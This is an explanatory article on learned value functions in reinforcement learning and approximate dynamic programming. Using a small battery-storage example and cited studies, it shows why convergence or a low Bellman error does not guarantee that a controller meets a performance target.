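# Performance guarantees for learned value functions: why a converged fit does not certify a controller

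## Value functions, controllers and performance targets

In many control problems, each decision changes what is possible later. A shop orders stock before it knows next week's demand, and a battery operator buys electricity before knowing tomorrow's price. Dynamic programming, which Richard Bellman developed in the 1950s, solves such problems by computing the lowest total future cost from every situation the system can be in. The best decision minimizes the sum of immediate and future costs. Reinforcement learning estimates the same kind of function from experience. When the function is too large to compute exactly, approximate dynamic programming replaces it with a fitted formula or neural network.

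Controllers built this way run real operations. *DeepStock* (2026) describes a learning algorithm that managed stock replenishment for every product the Chinese retailer Alibaba sold on its consumer platform as of October 2025. Results elsewhere are more mixed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites work from 2022 in which deep reinforcement learning matched strong rules of thumb on some classic inventory problems only after heavy tuning, and often performed worse than specialised methods.

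### A battery as the running example

*A Comparison of Approximate Dynamic Programming Techniques on Benchmark Energy Storage Problems* (Jiang, Pham and colleagues, 2014) describes a typical storage problem. A battery sits between a wind farm, the grid and a customer, and at every step the operator splits the available energy among six flows, within limits on capacity and charging speed. A much smaller version is enough to define the terms. A site uses one unit of electricity every hour and owns a lossless battery that holds one unit. Each hour the grid price is €20 or €60 per unit with equal probability, independently of past prices, and the site sees the current price before it acts.

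The state, s, is the information the decision depends on. Here it consists of the current price and whether the battery is empty or full, which makes four states. The action, a, is to hold (buy one unit for the site), charge (buy two) or discharge (buy none). The cost, c(s, a), is the hour's electricity bill. A controller, known as a policy and written π in most of the literature, is a rule that assigns an action to each state.

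The discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, makes later costs count for less by multiplying a cost t steps ahead by γ^t. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, call 1/(1−γ) the effective horizon, the time scale over which future outcomes still matter. Scott, Powell and Moazeni (2014), in *Least Squares Policy Iteration with Instrumental Variables vs. Direct Policy Search*, modelled a battery in 15-minute steps and found that factors of 0.99 or less gave short-sighted controllers that would not hold energy for long. They used 0.999, which lengthens the effective horizon from about a day at 0.99 to about ten days. The small battery example here uses 0.9 to keep the arithmetic short.

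The value function of a controller is its expected total discounted cost from each starting state:

V^π(s) = E[ c(s₀, π(s₀)) + γ c(s₁, π(s₁)) + γ² c(s₂, π(s₂)) + … ], with s₀ = s.

Much of the literature maximises rewards or profits instead. A cost is a reward with its sign changed, so every "max" in that literature becomes a "min" here, and lower values are better.

Nobody has to add up the infinite sum, because the cost from a state is this step's cost plus the discounted cost from wherever the system goes next, s′. This is the Bellman equation:

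V^π(s) = c(s, π(s)) + γ E[ V^π(s′) ].

The optimal value function V*, the lowest expected cost that any controller can achieve from each state, satisfies a version with a choice in it:

V*(s) = min over a of { c(s, a) + γ E[ V*(s′) ] }.

For the battery, the solution is €292 (empty, low price), €348 (empty, high price), €272 (full, low price) and €288 (full, high price). When the battery is empty and the price is low, charging costs €40 now and leaves a full battery, whose cost from the next hour on averages €280, so the total is 40 + 0.9 × 280 = €292. Holding costs €20 now and leaves an empty battery, whose cost averages €320, so the total is 20 + 0.9 × 320 = €308, which is €16 more than charging.

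A greedy controller makes that comparison using any function V̂, right or wrong. In each state it picks the action that minimises c(s, a) + γ E[ V̂(s′) ]. If V̂ is V*, the controller is optimal. In the example, the optimal controller charges at €20, keeps a full battery full at €20 and discharges at €60. A site that never charges pays €380 from the same starting state, an empty battery and a low price.

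### Four algorithms in outline

Value iteration starts from an arbitrary function, such as zero everywhere. It repeatedly substitutes the current function into the right-hand side of the equation for V* and takes the result as the new function. Chen and colleagues prove that each sweep over the states multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ. At γ = 0.9, a thousandfold reduction takes at most 66 sweeps. At γ = 0.999, the bound rises to about 6,900. Scott and colleagues blamed their high discount factor for computations that typically took two weeks per battery problem.

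Policy iteration alternates between computing the value function of the current controller, which only requires solving linear equations, and replacing the controller with the one that is greedy under that function. If the small battery's initial controller never charges and immediately uses up any stored energy, a single replacement yields the optimal controller.

Both methods need the probabilities with which the system moves from state to state. Temporal-difference learning does without them. It watches a fixed controller run and, after each observed move from s to s′ at cost c, nudges its estimate:

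V̂(s) ← V̂(s) + α [ c + γ V̂(s′) − V̂(s) ],

where α is a small step size. The bracket, the temporal difference, compares the old estimate with a fresh one made from a single observed step. Averaged over many steps, the nudges push V̂ towards a solution of the Bellman equation for that controller.

Q-learning aims at the optimum directly. It stores a number Q(s, a) for every pair of state and action: the cost of taking a now and acting optimally afterwards. After each observed move it applies

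Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ c + γ min over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ].

The greedy action is then the one with the smallest entry, and finding it takes no model of the system. QuantEcon's *Inventory Management via Q-Learning* applies this rule to a shop manager who knows the interest rate but no other parameters. With enough experience, the manager's ordering rule converges to the optimal one. The general guarantee requires that the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate and that the learner try every action in every state infinitely often (Buşoniu, De Schutter and Babuška, 2010, *Approximate dynamic programming and reinforcement learning*). The learner therefore has to take some actions that look bad, which is harmless in a simulator but may do damage on a real machine.

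### Why large problems need an approximator

All these guarantees assume a table with a separate entry for every state, or for every state and action. Such a table grows quickly as variables are added. The wind-and-battery problems that Scott and colleagues solved exactly mostly had 33 storage levels, 20 prices and 10 wind levels, or 6,600 states, and they were that small only because demand and the time of day were held fixed. Including the 96 quarter-hours of the day and ten levels of demand would give more than six million states. If a variable is continuous, no table can be complete. Even when a table fits in memory, learning its entries one by one may take too long. Jiang and colleagues reported that plain table-based value iteration, run on simulated experience, converges in theory but far too slowly to be useful on any reasonably large problem.

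An approximator V̂ replaces the table with a function that has fewer parameters, such as a weighted sum of features, a coarse grid of cells, or a neural network. Training repeatedly samples states, computes the right-hand side of the Bellman equation at those states using the current V̂, and adjusts the parameters to bring V̂ close to the computed values. The approximator usually cannot match all of these values, so even if training converges, it may not converge to V*. Many algorithms converge to the solution of a projected Bellman equation, in which the right-hand side is projected onto the set of functions the approximator can represent.

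Buşoniu and colleagues ran such a loop on a model of an electric motor, dividing the range of positions and speeds into cells. They declared convergence when no parameter changed by more than 0.001 between iterations. A fine grid of 10,000 cells converged after 118 iterations and a coarse grid of 400 cells after 160. The coarse grid represented the value function less accurately, but the stopping rule could not detect this because it measured only how much the parameters changed.

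For a harsher case with the small battery, suppose the approximator stores one number per price, ignoring the battery level, and after every sweep the fit averages the updated values for "empty" and "full". The loop converges to €190 at the low price and €210 at the high price. Under this function, a full battery is worth no more than an empty one, so the greedy controller never pays to charge. Starting with an empty battery at the low price, the predicted cost is €190, but the site pays €380.

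### Training error, value error, performance loss and the target

Training error is the quantity that the learning procedure reduces: the change in the parameters between sweeps, or the average misfit on the training sample. Value error is the difference between V̂ and the true value function it is meant to match, which is V* in the cases below. Performance loss is V^π − V*, the extra cost of running the learned controller instead of an optimal one. The performance target is a chosen limit on actual cost or on a failure rate. Chen and colleagues also distinguish value error from performance loss. They judge value estimates by the largest error over all states (the worst-case or sup norm), and learned controllers by the gap in the cost or reward they actually produce.

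Three candidate functions for the battery show how loosely these quantities are tied together.

| Function V̂ | Largest change in the next sweep | Largest value error | Actual cost from empty, low price | Performance loss there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact value iteration from zero, stopped after one sweep | €36 | €288 | €292 | €0 |
| V* with €10 taken off both "empty" entries and €10 added to both "full" entries | €19 | €10 | €380 | €88 |
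| Price-only fit, fully converged | €0 | €138 | €380 | €88 |

After one sweep of value iteration the values are far too low, yet the greedy controller is already optimal, because it depends only on comparisons between actions and the gap between "empty" and "full" is already right. The function in the middle row is never wrong by more than €10, but its greedy controller stops charging. Charging at the low price costs an extra €20 now, so it looks worthwhile only if the estimated saving from a full battery next hour is more than about €22. The true saving is €40, but the errors reduce the estimate to €20. Bertsekas (2010), in *Approximate Policy Iteration*, called the idea that a more accurate value function yields a better controller reasonable "but by no means self-evident", and added that it may be false in a given problem. Bounds do exist on how large the loss in performance can get for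 a given value error.

The converged fit in the bottom row has no training error left, as measured by its stopping rule, but its Bellman error reaches €30. The Bellman error is the difference between V̂ at a state and the immediate cost plus discounted V̂ at the next state, here under the greedy action and averaged over the next hour's price. Only the true value function has zero Bellman error in every state.

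A target concerns none of the first three columns of numbers except through the cost the site ends up paying, and that cost splits exactly in two:

V^π(s) = V*(s) + [ V^π(s) − V*(s) ],

the optimum plus the performance loss. Take the empty battery at the low price again, where the optimum is €292. With a target of €300, a controller may lose up to €8 against the optimum, and the one that never charges fails because of its loss. With a target of €400 the same poor controller passes, at €380. With a target of €290 every controller fails, however well anyone trains it.

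A planner can easily set an unreachable target by accident, by working out the best schedule for recorded prices with hindsight and asking the controller to match it. For the small battery, that schedule costs €286.50 on average, because it delays each purchase until the last cheap hour before a price rise. No controller that acts on present information can do better than €292. *GPU-Accelerated Dynamic Programming for Multistage Stochastic Energy Storage Arbitrage* (2025) warns that models with perfect foresight can greatly overestimate what storage earns, since operators must commit before they know the prices. *Control-Oriented Scenario Tree Construction through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the perfect-foresight profit as a reference but calls it "an unattainable upper bound".

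Loss can also be negligible. *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (2025) compared a learned ordering rule with the known optimal one on 100,000 randomly sampled products, and the two earned the same average reward to the second decimal. If the learned rule missed a target for average reward on those products, the optimal rule would miss it too, unless the shortfall was within rounding error. This comparison required knowing the optimal rule, which is unavailable for most problems large enough to need an approximator.

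Convergence concerns training error, while a performance target is a limit on actual cost. Scott and colleagues wrote that the convergence results then available for Q-learning with linear approximators "do not contain any performance guarantees". To show that a controller based on a converged fit meets its target, one has to bound the value error, bound the loss that this error can cause, and check that the optimal cost plus that loss is within the limit. A certificate is a checkable condition that implies a bound on performance or stability, and convergence alone implies no such bound.

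## What a converged fit has converged to

Training stops when the parameters stop changing. The final parameters may not be the ones that fit the true value function most closely, and neither the final parameters nor the closest-fitting ones necessarily produce the greedy controller that performs best.

All three differ in the small battery example. Suppose the approximator has a single parameter θ and predicts a future cost of θ when the battery is full and 2θ when it is empty, whatever the price. The true costs average €280 when full and €320 when empty, so the factor of two is a poor guess. With equal weight on the four states, the least-squares fit to V* is θ = 184. Training cannot compute that fit because it has no access to V*. The usual loop, which refits θ after each Bellman update, converges to about 87 when started from θ = 0.

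The greedy controller depends only on the gap between the two predictions, which is θ. It charges at €20 if 0.9θ exceeds 20, and at €60 if 0.9θ exceeds 60. Any θ between about 22 and 67 therefore produces the optimal controller.

| Setting | Prediction, full / empty | Root-mean-square value error | Actual cost from empty, low price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest fit to V*, θ = 184 | €184 / €368 | €79 | €400 |
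| Limit of training, θ ≈ 87 | €87 / €174 | €172 | €400 |
| A setting with the optimal controller, θ = 50 | €50 / €100 | €226 | €292 |

At 184 and 87, the controller values stored energy so highly that it charges at any price and never discharges. The site then pays €20 more than if it had never charged the battery. With the least accurate of the three settings, the controller runs the battery optimally.

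### The projected Bellman equation

The value 87 solves a projected Bellman equation. The equation is easiest to derive for a fixed controller π, where there is no minimum to take. Let V̂(s) = φ(s)·θ, where φ(s) is a list of features of the state and θ a list of weights. Temporal-difference learning, in its basic form TD(0), then updates the weights by

θ ← θ + α φ(s) [ c + γ V̂(s′) − V̂(s) ].

Over a long run the system visits each state s with some steady frequency d(s). Write (TV̂)(s) for the immediate cost plus the expected discounted V̂ at the next state. The average update is

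α Σ d(s) φ(s) [ (TV̂)(s) − V̂(s) ], summed over all states s.

Training can come to rest only where this sum is zero. The bracket is the Bellman error, and a zero sum means that, weighted by d, it is uncorrelated with every feature. That is exactly the condition for V̂ to be the least-squares fit to TV̂. Hence

V̂ = Π T V̂,

where Π replaces any function with its closest fit among those the features can represent, again weighted by d. The Bellman error need not be small in any state, provided it cancels out against the features.

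Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997) proved in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation* that this procedure converges with probability one, assuming linearly independent features, suitably shrinking step sizes, and data from one continuing run of the controller. They measured the distance between two functions by their root-mean-square difference under the weights d. Applying T shrinks that distance by at least the factor γ, and projecting never increases it, so applying T and then projecting is a contraction with exactly one fixed point.

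The same property limits how bad the solution can be. Bhandari, Russo and Singal (2018), in *A Finite Time Analysis of Temporal Difference Learning With Linear Function Approximation*, state the bound as

‖V̂ − V^π‖ ≤ 1/√(1−γ²) · ‖ΠV^π − V^π‖.

The left side of the bound has the error of the limit, and the right side has the error of the closest fit. By Pythagoras, the squared error of the limit equals the squared distance from V̂ to the closest fit plus the squared error of the closest fit. Since V̂ = ΠTV̂ and ΠV^π = ΠTV^π, the contraction makes the first term at most γ²‖V̂ − V^π‖². Moving this quantity to the left side gives the bound.

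At γ = 0.99 the factor is about 7, so if the best available fit is off by €5, the fit that training converges to may be off by about €35. A cruder argument gives the factor 1/(1−γ), which is 100 at this γ. At γ = 0.999, the value Scott and colleagues needed for their batteries, the two factors are about 22 and 1,000.

*Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, a shorter conference paper by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, gives the cruder factor as a special case of (1−λγ)/(1−γ). Here λ, between 0 and 1, sets how far the algorithm relies on observed costs over many steps instead of its own prediction one step ahead. With γ = 0.99, the factor is 100 for TD(0), where λ = 0, and about 11 for λ = 0.9. With λ = 1, the limit is the closest fit. Many experiments nevertheless found that the algorithm learns faster with λ below 1, so practitioners have a reason to accept the larger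 error.

More data does not remove this error. Bhandari and colleagues also showed that, with averaged parameters and suitable step sizes, the mean-squared gap to the solution of the projected equation shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of observations. This result does not bound the distance to V^π. The bound is also an average over the states that π visits, so it allows large errors in states that π rarely reaches but that a greedy controller built from V̂ may well visit.

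### Why the weighting of states matters

The convergence proof works only if d is how often the controller itself visits each state. If the current state is distributed according to those frequencies, so is the next, and an error can't gain weight as it passes from one state to the next, as it could under other weights.

Carvalho, Santos and Melo (2023), in *Multi-Bellman operator for convergence of Q-learning with linear function approximation*, reran a classic example with two states, one action and no costs. Both states lead to the second state. The approximator predicts θ for the first and 2θ for the second, so θ = 0 is exactly right. With γ = 0.9, the target in both states is 0.9 × 2θ = 1.8θ. A least-squares fit with equal weights gives

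θ_new = (1 × 1.8θ + 2 × 1.8θ) / (1² + 2²) = 1.08θ.

Any initial error therefore grows by 8% with each refit. When the system runs on its own, it stays in the second state after the first step. Weighting only that state gives θ_new = 0.9θ, so θ shrinks to the correct value. When Carvalho and colleagues sampled both states equally, the parameter of ordinary Q-learning went to infinity.

The battery fit has the same fault. When θ is below about 22, the controller never charges and uses up any stored energy, so every state leads to "empty", where the prediction is twice as large. Each refit then gives θ_new = 16 + 1.08θ. This update also has a solution at θ = −200, which assigns negative costs to a site that never earns anything. Training diverges if it starts below −200, and it reached 87 because it started at zero, above that threshold.

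Tsitsiklis and Van Roy showed that for any sampling frequencies other than the steady-state ones, there is a system and a set of features on which TD(0) diverges. A mismatch does not always cause divergence, but the steady-state frequencies are usually unknown, so the only practical way to get them right is to run the controller, on the real system or in a simulator, and learn from the states it visits. Even with the right frequencies, convergence is guaranteed only for linear approximators. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy also built a nonlinear approximator that diverges with those frequencies, and called the somewhat contrived example "a warning rather than a ban".

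### Q-learning: no solution, several solutions, no convergence

In Q-learning, the data and the target come from different controllers by design. The data come from whatever controller is running during training, while the update takes a minimum over actions, as the greedy controller would. The greedy controller also changes as the parameters change. The projected equation becomes Q̂ = Π F Q̂, where (FQ)(s, a) = c(s, a) + γ E[ min over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ], and the contraction argument no longer applies in general.

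Melo, Meyn and Ribeiro (2008), in *An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, gave a well-known sufficient condition for convergence under a fixed training controller. They have since published a correction that makes it stricter. The corrected condition requires, roughly, that the features of the actions taken in training outweigh those of every possible greedy controller, by a margin that grows with γ. If all feature vectors have the same length, it can hold only for γ below 1/√2 (about 0.71), an effective horizon of less than four steps. They wrote that such a condition "will seldom be met in practice". A fit may still converge when the condition fails, but convergence is no longer guaranteed.

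Sometimes a fit has nothing to converge to, because the projected Bellman equation has no solution. *Regularized Q-learning* (Lim, Kim and Lee, 2022) gives an example with three states and γ = 0.99. Only one state offers a real choice, so only two controllers matter. Assuming the first controller is greedy makes the equation linear, with a single solution, but that solution assigns a higher value to the second controller's action. Assuming the second is greedy gives a solution that assigns a higher value to the first controller's action. Neither assumption is consistent, so the equation has no solution.

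Several solutions can arise just as easily. Take a machine with one state and two actions, A and B, each costing €1 an hour. With γ = 0.9 the true future cost of either is €10. The approximator predicts θ for A and 2θ for B, and a coin toss picks the action during training. The average Q-learning update is then proportional to

1.5 − 1.15θ if θ ≥ 0, and 1.5 + 0.2θ if θ < 0.

The expression changes at θ = 0 because the action that looks cheaper switches from A to B there. The first part equals zero at θ ≈ 1.3 and the second at θ = −7.5, so there are two solutions. The solution at 1.3 predicts €1.30 for an action that costs €10. The solution at −7.5 predicts negative costs, and if training starts below it, θ decreases without bound. If each action earns €1 instead of costing €1, the constant 1.5 becomes −1.5. Neither part then equals zero within its own range, and θ decreases without bound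 from any starting point.

Mehta and Meyn (2026), in *Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning*, analysed this one-parameter case in general, assuming non-negative features and a training policy that ignores the current estimates. Training is stable and has a single solution if the mean squared feature is larger than γ times the mean product of the current feature and the largest feature available in the next state, with both means taken under the training policy. If it is smaller, there are two solutions when the feature-weighted average cost is positive and none when it is negative. Their proposition has these two signs reversed, but their formula for the average update and the parameters of their numerical examples both give the order stated here.

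Letting the training policy follow the current estimates fixes the problem in the one-state machine example. If training almost always takes the action with the lower predicted cost, the only solution is close to θ = 10, the correct cost of that action. In *Stability of Q-Learning Through Design and Optimism*, Meyn (2023) proved more generally that the projected equation has a solution and the parameters stay bounded when the training policy strongly favours actions with low predicted cost and explores a little at random. He left open whether the parameters converge. Mehta and Meyn have since proved that they do when there is a single parameter, though which solution the algorithm reaches may depend on the run. With two parameters, training may cycle forever instead.

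An algorithm may fail to find a solution even when that solution is unique. *A Switching System Theory of Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Lee and Lim, 2026) compares averaged Q-learning, which takes a small step towards the refitted parameters, with projected value iteration, which moves all the way to them. Both have the same solutions. In one two-state example, value iteration overshoots by a factor of about four each time and diverges, while Q-learning reaches the solution in a single step. In another example, with one state and a large feature, value iteration converges while Q-learning multiplies its error by −4 at every update. A smaller step size would make Q-learning converge in the second example.

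### Two solutions when the features contain the true function

Mehta and Meyn's main example shows that these problems can arise even when the features can represent the optimal function exactly. It has two states and two actions, each numbered 0 and 1, and γ = 0.75. The first of its two features is the optimal function Q*, so the weights (1, 0) are exactly right. The second feature is the optimal function for a different table of costs, chosen so that the weights (0, 1) also solve the projected equation when training is greedy.

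| State, action | True immediate cost | Immediate cost behind the second feature | Q* | Second solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 4.94 | 6.56 |
| 0, 1 | 1.03 | 4.49 | 2.92 | 8.57 |
| 1, 0 | 2.34 | 0.83 | 4.41 | 5.41 |
| 1, 1 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 1.92 | 3.68 |

The paper prints the 6.56 as 3.56, but its own matrices give 6.56.

The optimal controller takes action 1 in both states. The greedy controller of the second solution takes action 0 in state 0 and action 1 in state 1. The two cost tables agree for those two state-action pairs, so the second solution correctly predicts its own controller's costs, which are 6.56 from state 0 and 3.68 from state 1. The optimal costs are 2.92 and 1.92. Taking action 1 once in state 0 and then returning to the greedy controller would reduce the cost from 6.56 to 5.10. The second solution's estimate for this is 8.57, and greedy training never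 takes the action that would reveal the error.

A little exploration did not remove the second solution. When Mehta and Meyn trained with a nearly greedy policy that took one step in a thousand at random, the solution moved only slightly, to about (0.008, 0.994), and remained stable. In ten runs with the same settings and starting point, nine converged to the true function and one to the neighbourhood of the second solution. In a further 500 runs of 5,000 steps each, from a starting point they had chosen for the purpose, the two outcomes were about equally common. The runs in each set differed only in their random training data. A stopping rule based on parameter changes would accept both outcomes, although one gives a controller with more than twice the cost of the other from state 0.

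Purely random training removes the second solution in this example and leads to the true function from every starting point, although it caused the trouble in the one-state machine. Mehta and Meyn know of no theory that explains why it succeeds here, so they offer no general rule for choosing the training policy. Minimising the squared Bellman error instead does not help, because under nearly greedy training that objective has two local minima in the same example. Mehta and Meyn advise training many times, estimating the cost of each resulting controller by simulation, and keeping the best. They add that convergence theory is "of limited value if the performance of the resulting policy cannot be assessed", and note that performance bounds do exist for methods that divide the states into bins.

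### Algorithms that do converge

Several modified versions of Q-learning do converge. Lim, Kim and Lee add a penalty that pulls the parameters towards zero. With a large enough penalty, the penalized equation has exactly one solution and the algorithm converges to it, even on their three-state problem, where the original equation has no solution.

However, the solution is a different function. Lim and colleagues bound its largest error by the sum of two terms, one for the misfit of the features and one for the bias from the penalty. On the three-state problem, with their penalty weight, the bias term alone is about 200. The optimal controller earns about 20 in total there, so predicting zero everywhere would be off by only about 20, and the bound gives no useful assurance. The solution predicts earnings of 0.14 from the state with the choice, where the true figure is 20.6. It still ranks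 the two actions correctly, so the greedy controller happens to be optimal, but neither the convergence proof nor the error bound establishes that.

In *Understanding the theoretical properties of projected Bellman equation*, Lim and Lee (2025) reviewed other variants, such as those that hold the target fixed for a while or learn at two different speeds, and concluded that the points they converge to "remain not well understood". Lim and Lee also studied plain Q-learning under a condition on the features and the training data that guarantees a unique solution and convergence, and found an example in which the resulting controller is still suboptimal. When training is greedy apart from a fixed share of random actions, that share can change the number of solutions. In one of their examples, raising it creates a solution whose controller is optimal, but Q-learning cannot converge to that solution.

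Lee and Lim later gave a test that can be run before training, given a model of the system. Each possible greedy controller corresponds to a matrix that describes how one averaged update transforms the parameter error. If the error dies out under every sequence of these matrices, the solution is unique and averaged Q-learning converges to it exponentially fast. Passing the test guarantees convergence but does not limit how poorly the controller can perform.

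Carvalho and colleagues come closest to controlling what the fit converges to. Their algorithm computes each target by searching every sequence of actions several steps ahead, rather than looking one step ahead. For a sufficiently long search, the projected equation has a unique solution, which approaches the closest fit to the optimal function as the search lengthens. Four steps were enough on two classic examples where Q-learning diverges. The method needs a simulator or a learned model, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with the length of the search. Even with an arbitrarily long search, the solution approaches only the closest fit, which in the battery example gave a controller that cost €400 against an optimum of €292.

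## Judging a value function from recorded data

Practitioners judge a converged fit by its Bellman error, which measures how closely the fitted function satisfies the Bellman equation. They can check this on a log of recorded steps, each with a state s, an action a, a cost c and the next state s′, and they usually have such a log. They can't compute the value error directly because the true value function is unknown.

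In some fields, recorded data is the only data available. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give the examples of clinical trials, online education and recommendation systems, where people are part of the system, accurate simulators are hard to build and a bad controller can do harm.

Most methods that use recorded data fit functions of state and action. Below, Q^π(s, a) is the expected cost of taking action a in state s and then following controller π, and Q̂ is a fitted approximation to it.

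### Errors that cancel

Write Δ(s, a) = Q̂(s, a) − Q^π(s, a) for the value error. The Bellman error is

ε(s, a) = Q̂(s, a) − c(s, a) − γ E[ Q̂(s′, π(s′)) ].

Now substitute Q^π + Δ for Q̂ in both places. The Q^π terms and the cost add up to zero, because Q^π solves the Bellman equation. What remains is

ε(s, a) = Δ(s, a) − γ E[ Δ(s′, π(s′)) ].

The Bellman error is therefore the value error now minus the discounted value error one step later. If the two have the same sign, they largely cancel.

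*Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with two functions at γ = 0.99. The first is too high by 100 in every state, so its Bellman error is 100 − 0.99 × 100 = 1. The second is off by 1 in every state, with a random sign. If the errors in the possible next states average out to zero, its absolute Bellman error is 1. If there is only one next state, its absolute Bellman error is 0.01 half the time and 1.99 the other half, which averages 1. Both functions therefore have an absolute Bellman error of 1 on average, but their absolute value errors are 100 and 1.

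Applying the identity repeatedly, step after step, gives the value error in terms of the Bellman error:

Δ(s, a) = 1/(1−γ) × the average of ε over the states and actions that π visits from (s, a) on, with discounted weights.

This average keeps the signs of the errors, but practitioners usually report absolute or squared errors, which lose the signs. At γ = 0.99, an average absolute Bellman error of 1 is compatible with an average value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

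A constant offset does not change the greedy controller's choices, but it matters for a performance target. In the small battery example, where γ = 0.9, a prediction that is €80 too low in every state has a Bellman error of only €8, yet it would put the cost of never charging at €300 instead of €380.

### One missing step

The link between the two errors also depends on having data for every state and action that the controller visits. Fujimoto and colleagues' example has two states and no costs, so every true value is zero. The log contains a single step, from the first state to the second. Suppose Q̂ is 99 in the first state and 100 in the second. With a discount factor of 0.99, the Bellman error on the recorded step is 99 − 0.99 × 100 = 0, and it would still be zero if both predictions were a million times larger. Predictions of 0 and −100 give a Bellman error of 99, even though the prediction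 for the first state is exactly right.

The same thing happens with the battery if the log comes from a site that never charged. For the optimal controller, which charges at the low price, let x be the predicted cost of charging an empty battery at that price, and let y be the predicted cost of holding at the high price. No recorded step involves charging, so the data don't constrain x. The Bellman equation for y is y = 60 + 0.45x + 0.45y, which has a solution for any x. The true x is €292, which gives the correct y of €348. Setting x to €100 gives y ≈ €191, and the Bellman error is still zero on every recorded hour.

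### The benchmark experiments

Fujimoto and colleagues then tested whether these problems arise with neural networks on standard tasks. They used five simulated robots and evaluated an expert controller trained with a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm. One log came from the expert, and the others came from noisier versions of it. The noise level ranged from 0.1 to 0.5 and set both the share of completely random actions and the size of the disturbance added to the rest. They estimated the true values by running the expert in the simulator.

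They compared three ways of fitting Q̂:

- Direct minimisation reduces the squared Bellman error on the log, adjusting the predictions for the current and the next step together.
- Fitted Q-evaluation holds the next-step prediction fixed, fits the current prediction to it, then updates the fixed copy and repeats.
- The Monte Carlo method fits Q̂ to the total costs or rewards that followed each recorded step, without using the Bellman equation.

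With a million steps from the expert itself, direct minimisation had the lowest Bellman error, followed by fitted Q-evaluation and then Monte Carlo, but direct minimisation typically had the highest value error. The noisy logs widened the gap. For two of the robots, the table lists the mean squared Bellman error, then the value error as a percentage of the average true value.

| Robot and noise level | Direct minimisation | Fitted Q-evaluation |
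|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, none | 0.96 / 3% | 39 / 3% |
| HalfCheetah, 0.1 | 2.02 / 36% | 1,376 / 13% |
| HalfCheetah, 0.5 | 0.09 / 50% | 144 / 25% |
| Humanoid, none | 1.11 / 6% | 46 / 2% |
| Humanoid, 0.1 | 0.53 / 69% | 138 / 3% |
| Humanoid, 0.5 | 0.07 / 63% | 484 / 10% |

On all 25 noisy logs, fitted Q-evaluation had the higher Bellman error and the lower value error.

Missing data cannot be the whole explanation. In another test, the log was a single expert run of up to 1,000 steps, with no relevant step missing. On HalfCheetah, direct minimisation had an average Bellman error of 0.41 and a value error of 23.4, while Monte Carlo had a Bellman error of 2.76 and a value error of 2.75. Direct minimisation had the highest value error on all five robots, although on two of them Monte Carlo also had the lowest Bellman error.

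Among functions trained by direct minimisation and tested on the expert's own data, the correlation between Bellman error and value error ranged from 0.74 to 0.99. But on test data with noise level 0.1, the correlation was negative for all five robots, so functions with a lower Bellman error tended to be less accurate.

### Noise, and a partial rehabilitation

Fujimoto and colleagues chose deterministic robots because, when the next state is random, a recorded step gives only one sample of c + γQ̂(s′, π(s′)), while the Bellman error depends on its average over possible next states.

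In the battery example, the true costs of never charging are €380 at the low price and €420 at the high price. After discounting, the next hour's value is €18 above or below its mean, depending on the next price. The true function therefore has a mean squared error of 18² = 324 on the recorded steps, even though its Bellman error is zero. A function that predicts about €389 and €411 has an error of only 179. Minimising the error on the recorded steps would select this wrong function, however long the log is.

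*Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection* (Zitovsky, de Marchi and colleagues, 2023) proves that, with unlimited data, this excess equals the average variance of the one-step target. The paper's method removes the excess by training a second model for each candidate Q̂. This model predicts the target from the current state and action, which averages out the noise. The candidate's score is the mean squared difference between its values and the second model's predictions on held-out data. Since the second model is an ordinary regression, its settings can also be tuned on held-out data.

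They tested the method on twelve logs from four Atari games, with up to 100 candidate functions per log. The score measures how well a method's five top-ranked controllers performed, on a scale from the five worst (0%) to the five best (100%). Depending on the game, the new method averaged 65% to 95%, the uncorrected Bellman error 47% to 87%, and importance sampling, described below, 24% to 66%. Fitted Q-evaluation, which they ran on only one log per game because it requires so much computation, scored 98% on Pong but 34% to 53% on the other games.

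These results hold only if the log covers the states and actions well and at least one candidate has a low Bellman error. In a four-state test problem, when every candidate in a group had a high Bellman error, the one with the lowest error earned 0.185, while the best in the group earned 0.953. The method also takes almost a week per Atari log on six high-end graphics processors.

The findings are compatible with those of Fujimoto and colleagues, who used narrower logs and studied the accuracy of predicted values rather than the choice of a controller. *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) concludes that selecting a controller by Bellman error generally needs stricter conditions than estimating each controller's cost, but is easier to tune in practice.

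### Estimating the cost of an untried controller

Checking a performance target requires an estimate of the controller's actual cost. If the log comes from the controller in question, averaging the recorded costs is enough, and no value function is needed. For a failure rate observed over 10,000 independent runs, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, puts the true rate within 1.4 percentage points of the observed one with 95% confidence.

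Off-policy evaluation is the harder task of estimating a new controller's cost from a log that another controller produced. Importance sampling does this by reweighting whole runs. Let π_D(a | s) be the probability that the logging controller takes action a in state s, and π(a | s) the same for the new controller. Each recorded run of H steps gets the weight

W = the product over all steps t of π(a_t | s_t) / π_D(a_t | s_t).

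The estimate is the average over runs of W times the run's total discounted cost, where W measures how much more or less likely the run would have been under the new controller. This weighting makes the estimate correct on average. The method requires the logging probabilities, and the logging controller must have some chance of taking any action the new one might take. It needs no approximator, and it works even if the recorded state leaves out relevant information.

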